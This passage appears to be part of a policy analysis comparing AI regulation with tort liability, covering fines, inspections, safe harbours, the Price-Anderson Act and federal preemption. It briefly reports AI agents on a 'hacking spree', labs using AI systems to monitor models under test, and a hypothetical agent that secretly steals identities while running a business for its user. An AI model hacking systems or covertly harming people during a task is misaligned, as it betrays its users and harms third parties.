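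A regulator's mistakes weaken the incentive to take precautions. Suppose it catches 25% of developers that skip a precaution but also wrongly fines 5% of those that take it. Taking the precaution then reduces the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed $50 million to make the precaution worthwhile. This is another reason scarce expertise is a problem, since inexperienced inspectors are more likely to punish the wrong company.

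### Inspections, orders and personal liability

Inspections can raise the chance of detection, and good evidence shows that they can prevent harm. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. Injuries fell by 9.4% compared with similar uninspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. But the inspectors were looking for familiar hazards, and a frontier model is much harder to assess. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR and similar groups told Congress that many developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. An inspector would have to judge whether those monitors work.

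A regulator may also find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, Federal Reserve examiners had identified many of its weaknesses but had not forced it to correct them, and 31 of their criticisms were unresolved.

An order to adopt the precaution would close that gap, but without a fine it would be a weak deterrent. If inspectors have a 25% chance each year of catching the developer, the developer can expect to skip the precaution for about four years and save $40 million before it has to comply. A suspension would cost the developer more than an order alone. If a model earns $1 billion a year in profit, a 15-day suspension costs about $41 million, roughly the fine needed at 25% detection. Suspensions also deprive customers of the model, so an authority would have reason to reserve them for serious cases.

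California officials want stronger powers of this kind. In November 2026 they recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). They also proposed letting the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

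A company's shareholders bear its fines, while the executives who chose to skip a test may already have collected their bonuses. If an executive stands to gain $1 million from an early release, a 25% chance of a personal penalty will deter her only if the penalty exceeds $4 million, or if she also fears a criminal record or losing her career.

American food law has long held executives responsible. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem but had not. His fine was only $250. The prosecution did not have to prove intent, so ignorance was a poor defence. A similar rule for AI would give executives a reason to look for dangers, though it could also drive cautious people out of the job.

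### The case against a special regulator

George Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries often use regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. A rule that keeps out competitors can earn a few companies a lot of money while costing each customer very little, so the companies lobby much harder than customers do. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline industry, had not admitted any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

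AI developers have lobbied for both weaker and stronger rules. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request could be an attempt to burden rivals, but it could also be a sincere response to a frightening incident, since OpenAI had by then paused some internal work on its next model to improve security (Fortune, 2026). The details of the amendments would be better evidence of whether this is regulatory capture than OpenAI's support for them. Capture would be more likely if the amendments did little to reduce risk and required measures that OpenAI already took but smaller rivals could not afford.

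A regulator can also become too dependent on the companies it supervises. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and Boeing concealed important facts about its new flight-control software. After two crashes killed 346 people, the agency grounded the aircraft in the United States for 20 months, which an award of damages could not have done. The case supports the critics' fears about relying on industry expertise, but it also shows the value of an authority that can stop a dangerous activity.

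Fixed compliance costs burden small companies more. A $5 million safety programme costs a company with $10 billion in sales 0.05% of its revenue, but costs one with $50 million in sales 10%. The revenue threshold in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) avoids much of this problem, though the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may need further legislation in future.

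Rules can also become outdated quickly. The Hugging Face break-in revealed the gap in SB 53's reporting duty about six months after the law took effect. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency update the definition without new legislation, which would be faster but would give lobbyists another chance to weaken the rule at every revision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting early risks locking in ineffective rules, while waiting leaves the public exposed. They would start by collecting evidence from companies and checking it. This fits AEI's preference for disclosure over detailed rules, but it works only if the state can demand the evidence it needs.

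Finally, opponents argue that a special law duplicates general law. California sued OpenAI without one, and the company already faces private suits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. Another regulator could make companies answer the same questions again. A second ban on misleading customers would add very little, so an AI law is easiest to defend against this objection when it adds something general law lacks, such as routine inspections or a duty to keep records.

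### Comparing two imperfect institutions

Harold Demsetz (1969) criticised fellow economists for recommending government intervention after comparing a flawed real market with an ideal government. He called this the "nirvana" approach. Opponents of AI regulation can make the same mistake in reverse if they compare a regulator captured by industry with courts that measure harm perfectly. A fair comparison uses realistic assumptions about both regulators and courts, for the same kind of harm and the same developers.

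Suppose an authority costs $10 million a year and has a probability *r* of making the developer in the worked example take its precaution. Success would leave society $60 million a year better off, before counting the authority's cost. If the authority fails, suppose its rules still impose a useless burden of $15 million a year on other companies. Its average value to society, in millions of dollars a year, is

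60*r* − 15(1 − *r*) − 10 = 75*r* − 25.

The authority is therefore better than doing nothing if it succeeds more than a third of the time. But a legislature could repair liability law instead. Suppose a repair would add $5 million a year in legal costs and have an even chance of getting the developer to take the precaution. The repair would be worth an average of $25 million a year, so the authority would have to succeed more than two thirds of the time to be the better option. For a $1 trillion catastrophe that no developer could pay for, the repair would probably achieve nothing, and the authority would again need to succeed only a third of the time.

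A legislature could also use both the authority and the courts. Suppose the authority succeeds two thirds of the time. If its failures are independent of the courts' failures, at least one of the two succeeds five times in six, and together they are worth $30 million a year, more than either alone. But if they share the same obstacles, so that the courts never succeed when the authority fails, together they are worth only $20 million a year, less than either alone.

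The objection that the same obstacles would defeat both courts and regulators is strongest when a legislature wants regulation as a backup to better liability law. An authority that gets its evidence by subpoena depends on what the company chooses to write down and hand over, as does a claimant who relies on court-ordered disclosure. Inspectors who work inside the company and run their own tests would be a more useful backup, because they could find problems the company had not recorded.

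## How regulation changes the right to sue

A legislature that adds a regulator as a backup to the courts should check that the new law does not also prevent victims from suing. A developer's violation of a safety law can help a victim prove negligence, while compliance can help the developer defend itself. The law may also shield developers from liability if they meet certain conditions, or override the state law under which victims sue.

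### Breaking and obeying safety rules

Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by law was negligent in itself. The jury had to decide only whether the missing lights had caused the crash, not whether a careful driver would have used them.

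A claim based on a broken safety rule can fail if the rule was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English shipowner broke a rule requiring pens for livestock, and a storm washed a customer's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the customer lost the case because the rule was meant to prevent disease.

California's and New York's disclosure laws are aimed at catastrophes, so they might not help someone suing over a smaller harm. If a developer skipped a test it had promised and its chatbot then encouraged a teenager's suicide, a judge might decide that the law was not meant to prevent such a death. The family could still use the broken promise as ordinary evidence of carelessness. A legislature can also bar people from relying on a breach of the law in their own lawsuits, as California's consumer privacy law does for most violations.

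In a lawsuit, breaking safety rules normally hurts a developer more than obeying them helps. Courts usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but not as a full defence, since a careful company may need to do more than the legal minimum. Legislatures can give compliance more weight. Michigan barred most suits over FDA-approved drugs in 1995 and repealed the law in 2023.

### Safe harbours

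Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, would have given developers a safe harbour from claims over "critical harms", such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met the publication requirements would therefore have been protected even if its carelessness caused the harm. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires safety frameworks and outside evaluation.

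Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower safe harbour in 2025. According to the news site PYMNTS, it would apply only when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use the product. The developer would also have to publish its main design specifications and a model card, which describes what the model can and cannot do. A doctor who has this information can judge when to trust the model. But if she misjudges it and has too little insurance, her patient could not recover the rest of the damages from the developer.

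The effect of a safe harbour depends on its conditions. Suppose liability reform has raised the share of harm the developer pays for in the worked example to 60%, so the developer buys the $40 million precaution. If a legislature then protects any developer that publishes a safety plan from damages claims, this developer can publish a plan and drop the precaution, which would leave society $60 million a year worse off.

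A safe harbour that requires the precaution itself has the opposite effect at first. A developer at 30% expects to pay $60 million a year in damages without the precaution, so it will buy the precaution for $40 million if doing so removes all liability.

However, a developer protected by the safe harbour has no reason to do more. Suppose a second precaution costs $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of harm, whether or not the developer takes the first. Without the safe harbour, the developer would buy the second precaution, because it saves $15 million in damages, but not the first. With the safe harbour, it would buy only the first. Society would gain $60 million from adding the first precaution but lose $40 million from dropping the second.

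Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that conditional protection from liability gives companies less reason to exceed the official standard, so safety practices may stop improving while researchers still know little about AI safety. They think a broad, unconditional shield like Section 230 would be worse.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were reluctant to build nuclear power plants. One accident could ruin a company, and insurers would not offer enough cover. The act capped the industry's liability but required plant operators to buy insurance. Operators also needed a federal license.

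Under the Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear power site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if needed, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. With some 95 reactors, the total available is about $16 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider how to compensate the remaining victims but has set aside no money for them. In return for the cap, operators must give up several defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Congress extended the Act in 2024 until the end of 2065.

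The shared payments give companies a reason to watch each other. Suppose five AI developers set up a $16 billion scheme, in which each carries $500 million of insurance and all five share any further cost equally. After the $10 billion accident in the worked example, the insurer would pay the first $500 million and each developer would pay $1.9 billion. The $40 million precaution would save the developer that caused the accident only $24 million a year, including its lower premium, so it would not buy the precaution on its own. But the precaution would save the other four $76 million between them, which gives them good reason to insist on it. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

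The scheme would do much less to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe, because it would pay for only 1.6% of the harm. A precaution that cut the yearly chance from 0.02% to 0.01% would save the five developers and the insurer a combined $1.6 million a year. Nearly all the pressure to take that precaution would have to come from a licensing authority.

Van der Merwe and colleagues mention the Act only as an example of how legislation can replace judge-made tort law. Weil read them as suggesting that it might be a good model for AI, and rejected the idea. Weil thinks limiting liability makes sense if the main purpose is to compensate victims, but not if it is to reduce catastrophic risk. Weil trusts safety rules to prevent nuclear accidents but not AI catastrophes, and so wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst accidents.

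Even without the cap, a developer with $65 billion would not bear the full risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The cap would matter more for an accident costing $50 billion, because the developer could pay the full amount but the scheme would pay only $16 billion. A cap could also rule out the punitive damages that Weil proposes for near misses.

### Preemption and tort claims

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It can end a tort claim even if the federal law never mentions lawsuits, as two Supreme Court cases about medical products show.

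*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst inside a patient during heart treatment. Federal law barred states from adding safety "requirements" for medical devices that differed from the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that tort duties counted as requirements, which blocked most claims over devices that had passed the FDA's full review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who lost an arm because of an injection of an anti-nausea drug keep an award of about $6.7 million. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but Congress had not enacted a similar bar for prescription drugs.

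The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, preceded the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would preserve state laws of general application, laws on what happens after a model is deployed, and "any remedy existing under the common law". According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), product liability claims would survive. Families could therefore still bring claims like those in *Garcia* and *Raine*.

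That protection might have gaps, because the draft provides only that nothing "in this section" affects common-law remedies. A developer could argue that a claim conflicted with another part of the Act. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal statute stated that meeting a safety standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court nevertheless barred a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because federal officials had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. An AI developer might similarly argue that a suit conflicted with a federal decision to let companies choose their own safeguards.

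The draft would expressly protect the licensed private auditors who check developers' safety measures. After a catastrophe involving a model they had audited, victims could sue them only for death or serious physical injury, not for destroyed property, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An auditor that had followed the government's rules would be safe from any claim.

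Without such protection, few auditors might accept the work, because they are small companies and one mistake could leave them liable for a disaster and bankrupt them. But the protection would also remove a reason to be thorough. Bullock warns that under Illinois's law, little besides the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage developers from hiring lenient auditors. The federal draft relies instead on the threat of losing a licence.

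The draft would also help claimants by requiring developers and auditors to keep complete audit reports for at least five years. The public could not get these reports through a freedom of information request, but a judge could order a developer to hand them over in a lawsuit.

### Which state laws would survive

Trahan's office expected the June draft to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal versions. It would also override California's rules on disclosing training data and part of its law on labelling AI-generated content.

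Bullock expects courts to read the draft more broadly. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and judges often look at what a state law does instead of what it is called. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By the same reasoning, courts might find a state law on children's use of chatbots preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. A parent suing over a chatbot could then no longer cite a breach of that law as evidence of negligence.

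Bullock would accept replacing each state safety law with an equivalent federal one, but thinks the June draft goes much further. The draft would also block new state laws on model development through 2029, when the risks may be greater.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bipartisan draft takes the floor set by state laws and "turns it into a federal ceiling" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). States may exceed a federal floor but not a federal ceiling. Trahan's November revision moved towards a floor by leaving stronger state laws in place. The draft that leaked from Anthropic in October would override some state laws, but Stanciuc reported that the company considered that wording "not precise enough" and planned to rewrite it.

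### Frazier's case for uniform federal law

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. PYMNTS reports that the provision would have barred "legal impediments" to AI, including rules on liability. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, had supported the moratorium. Frazier argued that different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and hurt small developers most, since they would have to track dozens of state laws. Frazier thought it was too early to rely on tort law because society had not yet agreed on how AI should behave, and doubted that judges and state governments had the expertise to apply tort law consistently.

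Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, replied that disagreement about the risks is a reason to prefer liability, since courts can act without settling it first. Basic negligence principles are also much the same in every state. Under strict liability, a company would not have to follow different instructions in different states, because its only obligation would be to pay for the harm it caused.

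The amount a developer expects to pay could vary widely between states, even though Weil is right that one product can satisfy fifty liability rules more easily than fifty conflicting design rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that states already differ over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and may differ in the same way over AI misuse. States also have different rules for dividing damages among several wrongdoers. A small developer would have to plan for these differences, though a federal liability law could reduce them without abolishing claims. Weil accepts that there is an argument for such a law, but thinks the moratorium would have removed state liability without replacing it.

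A state could expand developers' liability through a law like SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the theft. If a court would infer that a human had acted intentionally, it could presume the same of the agent unless the developer proved otherwise.

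The June draft could block part of a law like this, because a new liability statute is neither common law nor a law of general application. The statute would probably survive where it covered harm from a deployed model, but a developer could challenge any part covering accidents during internal testing, like the Hugging Face break-in. Courts could still strengthen liability for such accidents, as Ramakrishnan proposes, but state legislatures might not be able to.

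### Lawsuits as a source of information

Even a good regulator may approve a product before anyone has discovered its flaws. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that lawsuits have an "information-forcing" function because they bring out evidence of dangers that appear only after a product is in use. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* describes Sharkey's proposal, which draws on the FDA's experience with AI medical devices. These devices can change after approval, so the agency has begun to rely more on monitoring them in use.

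A lawsuit exposed the danger of General Motors' faulty ignition switches after federal car safety officials had twice decided not to investigate crashes in which airbags failed to open. After Brooke Melton died in a 2010 crash, an engineer working for her family found that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually linked 124 deaths to the defect.

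Sharkey would adapt the rule in *Riegel* to preserve this benefit. A claim could proceed if the plaintiff presented evidence of a risk that the regulator had not considered when it approved the product. Suppose officials approved a chatbot after examining whether it could help hackers, and a family later sued over a suicide. The family's claim could proceed because the officials had not considered that risk. If they had, the family would need new evidence about it.

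The rule would give developers a reason to tell regulators about the dangers they find, since they could be sued over anything they left out. It might also tempt them to submit long lists of possible dangers and argue later that officials had considered everything. A court would have to ask whether officials had examined a risk or had only received a document mentioning it.

Confidential settlements can limit what regulators learn. The Melton family first settled with General Motors confidentially in 2013, before the recall. A law that relies on lawsuits for information could require developers to send the relevant evidence to the regulator even when a case is settled confidentially.

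### Does a bill add to liability or replace it?

Four questions help to answer this:

1. Can everyone who could sue before the bill still sue afterwards, and can states strengthen their liability laws later?
2. If the bill protects developers, do they have to reduce the danger to qualify, or only publish documents?
3. Can victims use the reports and audits that the bill requires as evidence?
4. If the bill reduces damages, does it replace the lost incentive with large enough penalties or compulsory insurance?

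| Law or proposal | Effect on lawsuits | Adds to liability or replaces it? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Keeps common-law claims against developers but protects auditors and blocks some state laws | Mostly adds for three years, while limiting state reforms |
| Trahan's November 2026 revision | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Adds, as far as state law is concerned |
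| Anthropic's October 2026 draft | Overrides some state laws | Depends on the promised rewording |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | Protects developers that publish safety documents, unless they act intentionally or recklessly | Replaces for the largest harms |
| Lummis's 2025 bill | Protects developers when professionals use their products | Replaces for that use |
| Price-Anderson Act | Makes claims easier to prove and ensures payment, up to a cap | Adds up to about $16 billion, replaces above it |

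If a safe harbour removes the liability of a developer at 30% in the worked example, the developer's gain from skipping the precaution rises from $10 million a year to the full $40 million. If a rule required the precaution and violations carried the June draft's maximum penalty of $1 million a day, the regulator would have to prove more than 40 days of violations a year to deter the developer, compared with just over 10 if victims could still sue.
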